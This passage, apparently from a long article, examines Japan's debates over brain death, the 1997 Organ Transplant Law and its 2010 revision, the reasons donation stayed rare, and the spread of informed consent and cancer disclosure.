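Only the second reason concerns brain death itself. The others concern whether a patient could trust a doctor who also wanted her organs, a worry that remained from the Wada case. Campaigners filed further complaints over kidney transplants until 1992. Prosecutors brought no charges in any of these cases, but according to Kokubo the threat was enough to hold surgeons back. One professor of legal medicine involved in the disputes wanted a trial because the prosecution would then have had to define death.

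### The 1985 criteria

The Ministry of Health and Welfare had set up a study group on brain death in 1983 under the neurosurgeon Kazuo Takeuchi. Its members studied more than 700 cases over six months and published new criteria in December 1985. Doctors could consider brain death only if they knew the cause of the brain damage, had confirmed it with a scan, and could do nothing to reverse it. They had to exclude children under six, and patients whose condition might come from drugs, cold or a metabolic disorder, since these can imitate brain death. They then looked for the following signs, which the health ministry later kept, with small changes, for the legal test:

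1. Deep coma, at the lowest point on the standard scales.
2. Fixed pupils at least 4 millimetres wide.
3. No reflexes that depend on the brainstem, such as blinking when something touches the eye, or coughing.
4. A flat electroencephalogram (EEG), the record of the brain's electrical activity.
5. No breathing without the ventilator. Doctors check this last, in what they call the apnoea test.

They had to repeat the examination at least six hours later and get the same result.

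The study group treated brain death as a medical condition that doctors could test for, and left the question of whether a brain-dead patient was dead to a consensus of the Japanese people (Morioka 2001, *Reconsidering Brain Death*). Meeting the group's criteria therefore did not establish that a patient had died.

This cautious step after Wada was defensible, because no scan can show whether the loss of the brain is the loss of the person. But the group did not say who would decide that a consensus existed or how large a majority it required. Kokubo describes the confusion that followed, in which some doctors wanted a law first, some lawyers wanted a consensus before any law, and other doctors wanted to start operating because they saw the question as purely scientific. *Japan attempts to define death* (The Press, 1985) reported a Medico-Legal Society poll in which three-quarters of the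 doctors accepted brain death but 80% thought the public was not ready for heart transplants.

### Nakajima, Tachibana and the defenders of brain death

Two journalists soon published bestsellers against the idea. Michi Nakajima's *Invisible Death* (1985) is about families at the bedside. A brain-dead patient on a ventilator is warm and moist, and Nakajima argued that ordinary people could not accept such a person as dead. Relatives had always been able to see death, and now they would have to take a doctor's word for it. She thought society might come to accept the removal of organs, but would never accept that the donor was already dead.

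The law scholar 加藤, in *法的死の諸問題（1）*, replied that something invisible to the naked eye may still be real. This is a good answer if Nakajima meant that brain death cannot be death because nobody can see it. It is a weaker answer to her point about families, who have to live with the moment at which their relative died. Matsui makes her point in the philosopher Martin Buber's terms, in which the patient is still a "You" to family and friends and looks alive, but may be an "It" to the staff and look dead. A few doctors were also torn. In *脳神経外科臨床における尊厳死*, Ohta (1992), a neurosurgeon who had treated many brain-dead patients, regarded them from a scientist's standpoint as "all but dead" but opposed the official policy because of their grieving relatives.

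Takashi Tachibana challenged the 1985 criteria on medical grounds. In *Brain Death* (1986), which sold more than 100,000 copies, he argued that they could show only that the brain's observable functions had stopped, not that its cells were dead. An EEG does not pick up activity deep inside the brain, so some cells there might survive. Tachibana thought some inner consciousness might survive with them, as it does in locked-in syndrome, where patients are aware but can hardly move. The philosopher Iseda (1994), in *脳死臨調答申から「臓器移植法案」へ*, takes irreversibility to be the central issue in the objection. A function may stop without being permanently lost, so Tachibana also wanted physical evidence, such as a test of whether blood still reached the brain.

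Defenders answered that the criteria were the strictest in the world, that expert panels had found them sound, and that in more than ten years no patient who met them had recovered. Kuramochi, in *脳死・移植・自己決定*, found these replies repeatedly in the 1997 parliamentary record. The absence of recoveries strongly suggests that the patients were beyond saving, but it does little to rule out lingering consciousness, because a patient who never recovers cannot report it.

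Kuramochi also noted that surgeons planned to give brain-dead donors a general anaesthetic while removing the heart, because the operation could otherwise set off sweating, a racing pulse and movement. He thought this showed that the nerves controlling the inner organs still worked, and asked whether such a body had lost its unity. Defenders of the brain-death standard could reply that the spinal cord alone produces such reactions, which is how official investigators had explained the movements doctors reported in some brain-dead patients.

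There was also a middle position close to what hospitals did. The jurist Yanagisawa (1987), in *脳死説について*, held that brain death was not death, but that nobody should demand treatment that would only prolong the patient's last hours. A witness later told a parliamentary hearing about a survey of treatment after a diagnosis of brain death. About 5% of patients had all treatment withdrawn at once, and about 5% received full treatment until the heart stopped. For the other 90%, doctors kept the ventilator running, reduced everything else and waited. Even when doctors withdrew all treatment at once, they recorded the time of death as when the heart stopped.

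### The Prime Minister's commission

In January 1988 the directors of the Japan Medical Association voted unanimously to accept brain death as the end of life. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations objected, as did the Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology, whose members feared that doctors might diagnose death too early in mentally ill and disabled people. Early in 1990 the government set up a Provisional Commission for the Study of Brain Death and Organ Transplantation under the Prime Minister's Office, chaired by Michio Nagai. The commission held public hearings and town meetings, published newsletters, and issued its final report in January 1992.

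Most members concluded that brain death was human death. They reasoned that a living person is an organism whose parts work together as a whole, and that a body without a working brain is no longer one. They believed society had already reached a consensus on this, and expected the remaining opposition to fade considerably.

A minority rejected the argument as an eccentric philosophical theory and held that a brain-dead patient was extremely close to death but still alive. They still accepted organ donation from such a patient, as an act of Christian love or Buddhist compassion, if the patient had clearly wished it. They argued that the surgeon would not be guilty of homicide, relying on a doctrine of Japanese criminal law under which special circumstances can make an otherwise illegal act lawful. Because both sides accepted transplants, the commission advised the country to go ahead with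 them without settling what death was.

Iseda thought this agreement was shallower than it looked. If brain-dead patients are dead, surgeons have no reason to extend organ removal to people in a vegetative state, who are plainly alive. But hospitals may start to treat the bodies as a store of parts. If the patients are alive and only near death, staff will probably treat them with more care, but the argument from compassion could also justify taking organs from others near death. The two views also lead to different rules on consent, because relatives have traditionally had a say in what happens to a corpse but cannot give away a living person's heart.

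Iseda also criticized the commission for treating the question as one of biology. When people call someone dead, they also mean that others may do things that were wrong before, such as holding a funeral, dividing the estate or removing the heart. Facts about the brain matter to that judgement but cannot settle it alone. Iseda argued that because the members did not ask what should follow from calling someone dead, they never found out exactly where they disagreed.

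### The bills of 1994 and 1997

On 12 April 1994 a group of legislators led by Churyo Morii submitted a transplant bill to the Diet. It counted brain-dead bodies among "corpses" and let relatives consent to donation when nobody knew what the patient had wanted. The commission's minority had firmly opposed donation on the family's consent alone, and the majority had not recommended it outright. Iseda could find no explanation for the change and guessed that the drafters expected too few organs otherwise. Critics took out newspaper advertisements against the bill. According to Asano (1995), in *脳死の考察*, the lower house committee did not start debating its substance until June 1995, and the bill never passed.

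By 1997 the Diet was considering two rival bills. Taro Nakayama's bill, a revised version of the failed one, contained a general statement that brain death was human death and now required the donor's own written consent. Seiichi Kaneda's bill treated a brain-dead patient as alive, but allowed surgeons to take organs if the patient had agreed in advance and the family consented. The lower house rejected Kaneda's bill and passed Nakayama's. In the upper house, Juji Inokuma and four colleagues then introduced a bill on the same principle as Kaneda's.

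Nakayama's supporters cited the 1992 report, opinion polls and statements by medical societies as proof of a consensus that the bill only confirmed. They also listed the patients who were waiting and noted that Japan, Pakistan and Romania were the only United Nations members that did no transplants from brain-dead donors. Inokuma's side cited other polls. It also argued that doctors would test perhaps 800 people a year for the sake of transplants, and that the Diet had no business imposing a new idea of death on the 850,000 or so who died each year in order to deal with those few. The strongest reply to Inokuma was that a surgeon who takes the heart of a living patient kills the patient, and that no consent can make this lawful.

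Kuramochi thought the two sides had more in common than they admitted. Under either bill, surgeons would use the same tests on patients in the same condition and would stop their hearts sooner than they would have stopped naturally. The remaining dispute was about how to keep the surgeon from being guilty of a crime. On this reading, the Diet spent three years on a legal technique and never asked why it was acceptable to use a brain-dead person for someone else's benefit but not a person in a vegetative state.

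On 16 June 1997, the final day of the upper house committee's work, Inokuma's bill lapsed around noon. That afternoon Noriyuki Sekine and others proposed a compromise amendment to Nakayama's bill, under which brain death would count as death only for people who had chosen to become donors. A senior health ministry official reminded the committee that the 1992 commission had considered a right to choose and found it unsuitable, because death should be an objective matter and a choice would make legal relations complicated and unstable. The donor-choice provision made Japan's law unusual, but it received less than an afternoon of formal debate, though newspapers had been reporting the idea for about a week. The committee passed the amended bill after about three and a half hours, and both houses approved it the next day.

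### What the law provided

The Organ Transplant Law took effect on 16 October 1997. Nomura and Ito, in *Developments in 1997*, go through it article by article.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 2 | Everyone must respect the donor's own wishes |
| Article 5 | The law covers the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys, other organs that the ministry specifies, and the eyes |
| Article 6(1) | Doctors may remove organs from a corpse, including a brain-dead body, if the person agreed in writing and the family does not refuse |
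| Article 6(3) | Doctors may make a legal diagnosis of brain death only if the person also agreed in writing to that diagnosis and the family does not refuse |
| Article 6(4) | At least two doctors with suitable knowledge and experience must make the diagnosis |
| Articles 11 and 20 | Nobody may buy or sell organs; the penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million yen, or both |
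| Supplementary provisions | Doctors may still take kidneys and eyes with the family's consent alone after the heart has stopped; the Diet will reconsider the law after three years |

No article of the law defines death in general. Article 6 applies the new criterion only to donors, so the old signs (no breathing, no heartbeat, wide pupils) remain the test for everyone else. Until a revision took effect in 2010, donors had to declare their wishes in writing beforehand. Under its guidelines, the health ministry accepted these declarations only from people aged 15 or over, by analogy with the Civil Code's minimum age for making a will.

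Suppose that two men, Sato and Ito, are in the same intensive care unit after strokes. Both are in deep coma, with fixed pupils, no brainstem reflexes and flat EEGs, and ventilators keep them breathing. Their doctors have made what Morioka calls a "clinical" diagnosis of brain death, which is provisional and made without the apnoea test, which might harm the patient.

Mr Sato has no donor card, so his doctors are not allowed to make a legal diagnosis of brain death. He is therefore legally alive until his heart stops, which may take days, and removing his heart before then would be homicide. His wife and children cannot change this, even if they all believe that he is dead and want to donate his heart. They can donate only his kidneys and eyes, after his heart has stopped.

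Mr Ito has signed a card agreeing to both the diagnosis and donation. A transplant coordinator asks his family, and they do not object. Two doctors who have no part in the transplant examine him, using tests that include the apnoea test, and examine him again at least six hours later. If he meets the criteria both times, he is legally dead, although his heart is beating as strongly as Mr Sato's, and surgeons may remove it. If his family had objected, the doctors could not have made the legal diagnosis, and he would still be legally alive, like Mr Sato.

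The choice was also limited. A man who believes that brain death is death but does not want to give his organs cannot be declared dead when his brain dies, because the legal diagnosis exists only for donors. Nishimori (2000), in *脳死否定論に基づく臓器移植法改正案について*, reports that the researcher Jiro Nudeshima had also pointed to problems with counting brain death as death only for transplants. Kaneda and Inokuma had proposed letting people donate a heart while remaining legally alive until it stops, but the law does not allow this.

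### The objection that death should have one definition

Many critics found it irrational that Mr Sato could be alive and Mr Ito dead when their bodies were in the same state, because they held that death must be the same for everybody. The American lawyer Alexander Capron had raised a similar objection to what he called a "bifurcated legal standard". Nomura and Ito describe a further difficulty in criminal law. Article 202 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who kills a person with that person's consent, which means that people may not dispose of their own lives. It is then hard to see how signing a card can let them decide when their lives end, especially when their relatives can overrule them.

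Morioka defended the law and called its principle "pluralism on human death". He thought that people's understanding of death shapes how they understand life and themselves. It belongs to personal philosophy and religious belief, in his view, and neither accepting nor rejecting brain death is irrational. Many Japanese who reject brain death believe that a warm, living body is part of the person, and Morioka thought that doctors who imposed the legal diagnosis on someone who had never accepted it would deeply wrong that person. He limited the choice to brain death and the traditional criterion, arguing that a person who can breathe unaided is alive, even if that person has written otherwise.

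Morioka had a precedent in New Jersey, where brain death is the default criterion but people can refuse a declaration of it on religious grounds. In Japan the traditional criterion was the default and brain death was an exception that donors claimed, so a person who had never thought about the question was still legally alive after brain death.

The family's veto does not fit easily into this defence. Morioka justified it by saying that a death happens to the relatives at the bedside as well as to the patient. But if the right to choose one's own criterion of death is as important as he says, relatives should not be able to override the choice. He conceded that this part of the law needed more public discussion.

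The objection about one definition is strong if "dead" is a purely biological description, because biology does not depend on what a person has signed. Iseda's point about what follows from calling someone dead gives Morioka a partial answer, since people's wishes properly affect how others may treat them. But a legislator who accepted that answer could have treated both patients as legally alive and Mr Ito's card as permission to take his heart. Kaneda's bill took this approach. The Diet instead chose to call Mr Ito dead, which spared surgeons the charge that they were killing their donors.

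### What the public thought

Pollsters often asked about brain death because so much depended on whether a consensus existed. In November 1984 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* found nearly 40% strongly opposed to recognizing brain death. The broadcaster NHK recorded 38% in favour of brain death and transplants in October 1988, 41% in March 1990 and 47% in October 1990. According to Morioka, more than fifteen years of polls showed that 40–50% regarded brain death as death and 20–40% did not. More people accepted it than rejected it, but this was hardly the consensus that the 1992 majority had found. Morioka thought the level of doubt was about the same in the United States, and noted that 30% of members of the German parliament had supported a bill declaring that brain death was not death.

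The compromise was more popular than either definition. In a May 2000 survey, the Prime Minister's Office asked what surgeons should need before removing organs from a brain-dead donor. Seventy percent of respondents wanted both the donor's prior declaration and the family's consent, and about 21% thought the declaration alone was enough. Only 2.1% would have accepted the family's consent alone, as the failed 1994 bill proposed.

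Sato, Akabayashi and Kai (2005), in *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking*, asked what people thought of how the law had been made. In January 2002 they posted questionnaires to 3,000 people in 15 cities and towns, and 34.5% replied. Almost all the respondents (97.2%) had heard of the issue, but 43.3% did not know of any government effort to deal with it. Of all respondents, 26.3% rated those efforts positively and 30.6% negatively, so a little under half of those who knew of the efforts approved.

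These figures are rough because two-thirds of the questionnaires are missing. People who care about a subject are more likely to fill in a form about it, so the share of the whole population who had noticed nothing was probably higher than 43.3%. Respondents also had to recall when they had first paid attention to a debate that was by then many years old.

The commission had tried to involve the public, but only 8.3% of those who answered the question said they had formed their opinion during its years of work, compared with 29.2% in the period when the Diet passed the law. About 30% still had no settled opinion in 2002. Sato and colleagues suggest that the government's hearings and town meetings did more to consult people than to involve them. When asked about future discussions of bioethical policy, 61.8% said they would not take part, and half of these said one reason was that experts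 knew better.

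## Why organ donation stayed rare after the law

The 1997 law let surgeons take organs from brain-dead donors, but only 86 people became such donors in the almost thirteen years before its revision took effect. The Diet had meant to reconsider the law after three years but did not revise it until 2009. The number of brain-dead donors has since climbed to 155 a year, still very low for a country of about 123 million. Writers on the subject usually blame Japanese beliefs about the body and death, the distrust of doctors that followed the Wada case, or hospitals that lack the staff and routines to find donors.

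### What the revision changed

The main change, in force since 17 July 2010, affected patients who had not made their wishes known. The table is based on one in the Ministry of Health, Labor and Welfare's *Enforcement of Amended Organ Transplantation Law* (2011).

| Patient's wish | Family | 1997 law | Since July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in writing | Consents, or the patient has no family | Allowed | Allowed |
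| Agreed in writing | Refuses | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Refused | Any answer | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Unknown | Consents | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Unknown | Refuses, or the patient has no family | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The revision also allowed children under 15 to become donors if their families consent in writing, but doctors must exclude babies under 12 weeks old and anyone under 18 they suspect has been abused. A refusal is valid at any age, even if unwritten, according to the health ministry (厚生労働省) guidelines.

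Brain death still does not count as death outside organ donation. Kato (2013), in *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death*, notes that the traditional heart-and-lung criterion remained the default, and that some critics had objected to the original draft of the revision because it tried to adopt a different definition. For example, the wife of Mr Sato, the stroke patient without a donor card, can now donate his heart. If she consents and he meets the legal criteria, he is legally dead while his heart is still beating, but if she declines, he is legally alive until it stops.

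This weakens Morioka's defence of the law, which rested on each person's right to choose a criterion of death, because Mr Sato never chose one. Kato thinks the revision in effect presumes that a silent patient was willing to donate and presents this as the family's decision. *Organ Transplant in Present-Day Japan* (Czekajewska and Jaworowicz-Zimny, 2021) reports that Honganji, the largest school of Shin Buddhism, protested to the president of the upper house about letting families decide.

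### Donors and waiting lists

Takaki, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan*, report 1,064 brain-dead donors from 1997 to the end of 2024, of whom 843 (79.2%) donated on their family's consent alone. The 1,064 probably leaves out the 86 donors from before the law was revised, because the health ministry's annual figures add up to 1,042 by March 2024 and 1,181 by March 2025. By March 2026 the total was 1,336.

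The number of brain-dead donors grew slowly at first, from 39 in fiscal 2010 (Japanese fiscal years start in April) to 50 in fiscal 2015, and then reached 94 in fiscal 2019. It fell to 60 in the first year of the pandemic, then rose every year to a record 155 in fiscal 2025.

For a long time, the revision changed the kind of donor more than the number of donors. In 2000, 71 of Japan's 76 deceased donors gave organs after their hearts had stopped, while in 2020, 68 of 77 gave them after brain death (Vargas Meza and Oikawa 2024, *Japanese Perception of Organ Donation and Implications for New Medical Technologies*). This still helped patients, because a brain-dead donor can give more organs. *Organ donation after extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Yumoto, Tsukahara and colleagues 2024) studied donors who had suffered a cardiac arrest and reports a median of five organs per donor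 after brain death and two otherwise.

Takaki and colleagues put the waiting list at about 16,000 people, of whom some 600, or 4%, receive an organ each year. By the end of March 2026 the list had passed 17,000, according to *Over 17,000 Waiting for Organ Transplants in Japan*, an article on Nippon.com. In fiscal 2025 surgeons transplanted 126 hearts, 149 lungs, 141 livers and 293 kidneys from deceased donors, by the health ministry's count. Counting the 155 brain-dead donors and 14 whose hearts had stopped, Japan had about 1.4 deceased donors per million people. Spain, the world leader, had 53.2 in 2025 (Público's *España revalida su liderazgo mundial en donación de órganos*, 2026).

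### Where potential donors are lost

Only certain hospitals may take organs from brain-dead donors, mainly university hospitals, emergency centres and neurosurgical training hospitals. In 2026 there were 922 of them. The health ministry asked how many of their patients in 2025 had been in a condition that the legal tests would probably confirm as brain death, and 920 replied. Combined with ministry data from the Japan Organ Transplant Network, which matches organs to patients, their answers give these figures:

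| Stage in 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| Doctors judged the patient probably brain-dead | 6,466 |
| Staff asked the family if they wanted to hear about donation | 1,082 |
| The hospital contacted the Network | 447 |
| The Network judged the patient suitable | 261 |
| A coordinator explained donation to the family | 218 |
| Surgeons removed organs | 144 |

For five in six patients, no one asked the family. Some of these patients were medically unsuitable, though the ministry does not say how many. But an earlier ministry-funded estimate, based on replies from 612 hospitals, also suggests that most families were never told about donation. About 4,412 patients had died after passing through such a condition, and doctors had diagnosed it in only 1,363. When they did diagnose it, they usually told the family (1,113 cases).

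### Hospitals without staff or routines

If hospitals are the main obstacle, potential donors should be missed before their families get to decide, and the 2025 figures show this pattern. There should also be more donors at hospitals where staff have the time and a routine for identifying them.

At the end of March 2026, 465 of the 922 hospitals had the required arrangements, 105 were planning them and 352 had no plans. Only 323 had ever had a brain-dead donor, and 98 of those had had just one. According to the 日本時事新聞 news report *脳死とされうる6466人、臓器提供は144人 厚労省委員会が11日に提供体制を審議* (2026), 305 hospitals without plans said they could not find enough nurses, anaesthetists and other staff, and 202 had no doctor able to determine brain death properly. The health ministry also lists the cost of end-of-life care and donation among the reasons hospitals give up on a case.

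About 80% of recent donations began with a member of staff raising the option, and even in equipped hospitals this often depends on one doctor. In a ministry survey in summer 2026, 345 of 563 hospitals had no written material on donation and left the explanation to the doctor concerned. In 295, the same doctor both explained the patient's condition and raised the option of donation. Some respondents found it hard to judge how the family felt, and thought colleagues avoided the subject because of the strain.

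Takaki and colleagues tested more directly whether hospital organization matters, using a 2024 questionnaire sent to the 148 hospitals that had had a brain-dead donor between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 84 replied. Almost all had in-hospital donor coordinators, usually nurses with other duties, and about half searched systematically for potential donors. Hospitals with six or more coordinators raised donation with a median of 1.7 families a year, compared with 0.3 at other hospitals. The median was 1.3 at hospitals that searched systematically and 0.3 at those that did not. Hospitals that raised donation more often also had more donors (a correlation of 0.48).

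The link to actual donations is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Takaki and colleagues write that systematic searching went with significantly more donations, but their results show a median of 0.3 donors a year with or without it. Only hospitals with a full-time coordinator had significantly more, 1.3 against 0.3, and there were 15 of them. The comparison does not adjust for size, and a large hospital is likely to have both more coordinators and more dying patients. Joining the ministry's support scheme, in which experienced hospitals train others, made no measurable difference. The survey also left out every hospital that had not had a donor in those years, and these probably have the weakest arrangements. The survey supports the view that staffing affects how often families hear about donation, but it can't show how many donors better staffing would produce.

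The government has nonetheless acted on the organizational explanation. Until December 2025, hospitals were supposed to avoid transferring patients for donation because such patients are very unstable, so a person with a signed card who was dying in an unequipped hospital might have had no way to donate. The ministry now permits these transfers. It has also let trained coordinators on a hospital's own staff obtain the family's consent, with an outside coordinator present. In January 2026 it licensed the first regional agency to share the Network's work, because the Network's coordinators had sometimes been too busy to take a case. It has requested 2.9 billion yen for transplant policy in fiscal 2027, double the previous budget.

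On 25 November 2026 the health ministry also proposed cutting the apnoea test for adults from two rounds to one, starting in April 2027. The test can lower a patient's blood pressure, which has prevented some donations (日本時事新聞's *脳死判定の無呼吸テスト、成人は2回から1回に 厚労省が省令案、2027年4月施行*, 2026).

### Distrust of doctors

If the suspicion left by the 1968 transplant still kept donation rare, we would expect families to refuse mainly because they fear what doctors will do, and donation to recover only as memories fade.

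Some evidence fits this explanation. In a Cabinet Office poll in July 2025, 28.4% of those who had not recorded a wish about donation gave unease as a reason. Takaki and colleagues warn that staff who look for potential donors without the backing of the whole hospital risk accusations of "organ harvesting". But unease can have many causes, and the poll figures do not show whether the Wada case is one of them. Newer suspicions also circulate online. Vargas Meza and Oikawa examined 638 Japanese-language YouTube videos on donation and found that the misleading ones often alleged organ trafficking, a charge that Chinese-American media had helped to spread.

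The distrust from 1968 probably limits donation more through the rules it helped to produce, which make donation laborious for hospitals, than through families' memories of the case. Terunuma and Mathis (2021), in *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination*, note that the compulsory EEG needs skilled staff and equipment that many hospitals lack. Doctors also keep treating patients for fear of lawsuits or public criticism.

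### Beliefs about the body and death

Several beliefs and customs might discourage donation. Czekajewska and Jaworowicz-Zimny describe *gotai manzoku*, the ideal of an intact body, and the fear that a soul cannot rest if its body is incomplete. The belief that a warm body is still part of the person, which Morioka described, may have the same effect. Under the custom of reciprocal giving, people owe a great deal to their family and circle but little to strangers, and a donor cannot expect any return from an unknown recipient. The anthropologist Margaret Lock found that many potential donors would agree if they could first establish a relationship with the recipient.

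Religious teaching itself is a weaker explanation. The main Buddhist schools accept donation under conditions, and Shinto has no official position. In 2009 an association of Japan's main religious groups criticized the revision, but did not object to donation by people who had consciously chosen it. Kato thinks religion and culture shaped the law, but lists reasons for doubt. Japanese people cremate their dead, which is hard to reconcile with reverence for the intact body, and in some polls most people accepted brain death as early as the 1980s. As evidence of religious and cultural influence, Kato points out that in the 2009 vote every party except the Communists let its members vote as they chose, which rarely happens in Japan.

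If such beliefs were the main obstacle, most people should say they do not want to donate. In the 2025 poll, 42.4% wanted to donate, 23.6% did not and 33.0% were undecided. Only 19.9% had recorded a wish. While 92.1% would respect a relative's recorded decision to donate, 85.0% would find it a burden to decide for a relative who had left none. Polls overstate what people will do at a bedside, and only 1,515 of the 3,000 people sampled answered this one. Even so, the typical family in these figures is unsure what the patient wanted, which is a different problem from believing that donation is wrong.

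The recent growth in donation is also hard to explain by changes in belief. Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025 the number of brain-dead donors almost doubled, from 79 to 155, while the share of people willing to donate rose from 39.5% to 42.4% in two polls that used the same postal method.

Other kinds of donation help separate the beliefs. Among people whose hearts had stopped, 609 donated their eyes in fiscal 2025, but only 14 donated kidneys. Someone who wants the body left whole has the same reason to refuse both. A more likely explanation for the gap is that kidneys deteriorate quickly without blood, so a surgical team must be ready when the heart stops, while corneas can be removed hours later.

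Japan is among the world's leaders in living organ donation, especially of kidneys. In 2007 it had 11.1 living donors per million people and only 0.8 deceased ones. Living donors undergo surgery that does them no medical good, so a general objection to cutting a healthy body cannot explain the shortage of deceased donors. Reciprocal giving is a better explanation, since living donors mostly give to relatives. But the two rates are linked, because a shortage of deceased donors gives families a strong reason to donate to a relative.

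### South Korea, and how much culture explains

South Korea passed a transplant law in 1999, two years after Japan, and shares the Confucian emphasis on family duty that many writers blame for the rarity of donation in Japan. The two laws are also similar. Terunuma and Mathis explain that in South Korea brain death counts as death only for donation, and that donation needs the family's consent. A committee that includes lay members must also agree unanimously that the patient is brain-dead. On paper, the Korean procedure is no easier than the Japanese one.

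South Korea has had roughly eight deceased donors per million people in recent years, several times Japan's rate. A Japanese health ministry committee noted in 2024 that Japan trailed other Asian countries as well as the West. Korean doctors may test for brain death without the family's consent, whereas in Japan a family that does not want to donate can stop the legal test. Since 2011 Korean hospitals have also had to report patients who may be brain-dead to a national agency, and the number of donors about doubled over the next five years. Japanese hospitals have no such duty, and Japan loses most of its potential donors at the reporting stage.

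There are still two good arguments for the cultural explanation. South Korea's donation rate is also far below Spain's, so a heritage it shares with Japan might hold both countries back, even if it can't explain the difference between them. The failure to ask families may be cultural too, because a Japanese doctor who doesn't mention donation may be sparing the family a painful conversation, as social custom expects. If Japanese society had wanted more transplants, hospitals might have built better systems long ago.

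Both replies have some force, but Czekajewska and Jaworowicz-Zimny point out that Spain is a family-centred country too. Strong family ties alone therefore cannot keep donation low. The second reply makes the role of culture hard to test, because almost any hospital failure can be attributed to culture. It also counts as culture something that a pamphlet for every family or a coordinator's visit could change.

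The 2025 figures allow a rough comparison of the two obstacles, families' reluctance and staff not asking. If every family whom staff asked had wanted to hear more, and every family who met a coordinator had consented, Japan would have had about 530 brain-dead donors, or 4.3 per million people, assuming the same share of patients was ruled out along the way. If families had refused as often as they did but staff had asked all 6,466 of them, there would have been about 860 donors, or 7 per million, close to the South Korean rate. The second estimate is probably too high, because doctors are likely to raise donation first with the families of suitable patients. The first estimate includes some cases that failed for reasons other than reluctance.

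On this evidence, beliefs about the body and death explain a small part of the difference between Japan and South Korea. They may explain more of the difference between Japan and Spain, though differences in practice matter there too. Yumoto and colleagues note that Japan has not widely introduced planned donation after circulatory death, in which doctors withdraw treatment and wait for the heart to stop, and Spain gets a large share of its donors this way. Culture's clearest effect was on the law, which makes brain death optional and lets the family refuse. The reforms of 2025 and 2026 keep both provisions and change only how hospitals find, test and move donors.

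## Informed consent and the role of the family

In Japan, relatives had a say over the care of living patients long before the transplant law gave them a say over organ donation. Until the 1980s, doctors who diagnosed cancer usually told the family and let them decide whether to tell the patient, even when the patient was able to understand. Families often decided against it, and the doctor then gave the patient a milder diagnosis. Powell (2006), in *Cultural context in medical ethics*, reports that doctors also hid other illnesses, including HIV infection, and sometimes dispensed medicines with the labels removed.

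Powell doubts that doctors withheld diagnoses out of contempt for patients, because even Emperor Hirohito's doctors did not explicitly tell him in 1988 that he had cancer. He probably worked it out from his treatment, as many patients did. Macer (2003), in *Japanese Bioethics*, describes dying people who pretended not to know for the sake of relatives who were also pretending.

*Bioethics Across the Globe* (Akabayashi, 2020) describes a case from the late 1980s in which a 62-year-old woman came to a Tokyo hospital with gall bladder cancer that had spread to her liver and back. The doctor told her husband and son, who asked the doctor not to tell her, saying that while healthy she had said she would not want to know. The doctor told her that she had no cancer yet but would develop it without treatment. She asked nothing more, and died four months later.

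### Translating the term

Informed consent attracted wide attention in Japan during the 1980s. In 1990 the Japan Medical Association declared that doctors should obtain it, and *setsumei to doi*, "explanation and consent", became the official translation. The association's *Summary of the Report on Information from Doctors and Consent of Patients* (1991) rejected adopting the American version "intact" and called for one that took account of Japanese sentiment, history and culture. It asked doctors to explain the disease, the proposed treatment, its risks, the alternatives and the likely outcome. The patient would then consent to "the procedures which the physician proposes to take".

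The association was much more cautious about cancer. It said that before telling a patient the diagnosis, a doctor should have a clear purpose, a receptive family, a good relationship with that family and a way of supporting the patient afterwards. Two of these four conditions concern the family, and none concerns what the patient wants. A government task force had recommended more disclosure in 1989, though it too wanted doctors to assess the patient's stability and family first.

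The physician Atsushi Asai, in *Barriers to Informed Consent in Japan* (1996), objected that "explanation and consent" leaves out the central idea, the patient's right to be informed and to decide. Masaki, Ishimoto and Asai (2014), in *Contemporary issues concerning informed consent in Japan*, compare the phrase with the seven elements that Beauchamp and Childress list: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, recommendation, understanding, decision and authorization. They find that the phrase turns consent into a doctor's duty and misses the last two elements. Although it contains the word "consent", a patient who agrees to a plan the doctor has already chosen does less than one who chooses.

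After much debate, the katakana form *infōmudo konsento* became the usual term, according to Akabayashi. "Bioethics", by contrast, had become common in translation, as *seimei rinri*. Dissatisfaction with the Japanese translation of "informed consent" probably helped the borrowed term catch on, but the translation is still in use. In *Reevaluating the Importance of Informed Consent in Japan*, Yanagimoto, Imafuku and colleagues (2025) urge doctors to replace it with the English term, which they think better conveys a two-way exchange.

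Borrowing the English term has not prevented misunderstanding either. Masaki, Ishimoto and Asai have heard Japanese doctors say "I will do informed consent", or complain that they have already "done" it when a patient keeps asking questions. In the original sense, only the patient can give consent, and the doctor obtains it. Masaki and colleagues suspect that some doctors misuse the term because it is a foreign word whose meaning they never learned. They base this on their own experience as clinicians and concede that they have no proper survey. If they are right, the change of vocabulary that Yanagimoto and colleagues want will achieve little without the regular compulsory training they also propose.

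### How quickly doctors began to tell patients

Figures on disclosure show a rapid change, but researchers asked different people about different patients. The table combines figures from Powell and from Yanagimoto and colleagues with two from works on particular illnesses, *Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients* (2006) and the review *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* (2024).

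| Date | Whose answers or records | Result | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Doctors, about their own practice | 13% usually told patients they had cancer | Powell |
| 1993–1998 | A study that followed disclosure over time | Rate rose from 27% to 71% | Powell |
| 1995 | Bereaved families, surveyed by the health ministry | Under 30% of patients had been told | Yanagimoto and colleagues |
| By 2006 | Health ministry study of terminal cancer patients | 46% had been told | *Psychological process* |
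| 2011 (published) | Study of patients with malignant brain tumours | 41–62% told, depending on age and tumour | *Conspiracy of Silence* |
| 2016 | Registry of designated cancer hospitals | 94% told | Yanagimoto and colleagues |

The 13% and 94% figures for disclosure aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of doctors and the second is a share of patients at specialist hospitals, where people go for treatments that are hard to disguise. The lower figures from later years concern people who were dying or had brain tumours. The rise from 27% to 71% is the best evidence of how fast disclosure spread, because both figures come from a single study. It suggests that telling the patient went from the exception to the rule within about five years.

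The change has not reached every patient. *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* (2023) reports that 94.6% of the hospital staff surveyed explained a young patient's condition when it was minor, 73.2% when it was life-threatening and 26.8% when they expected no cure.

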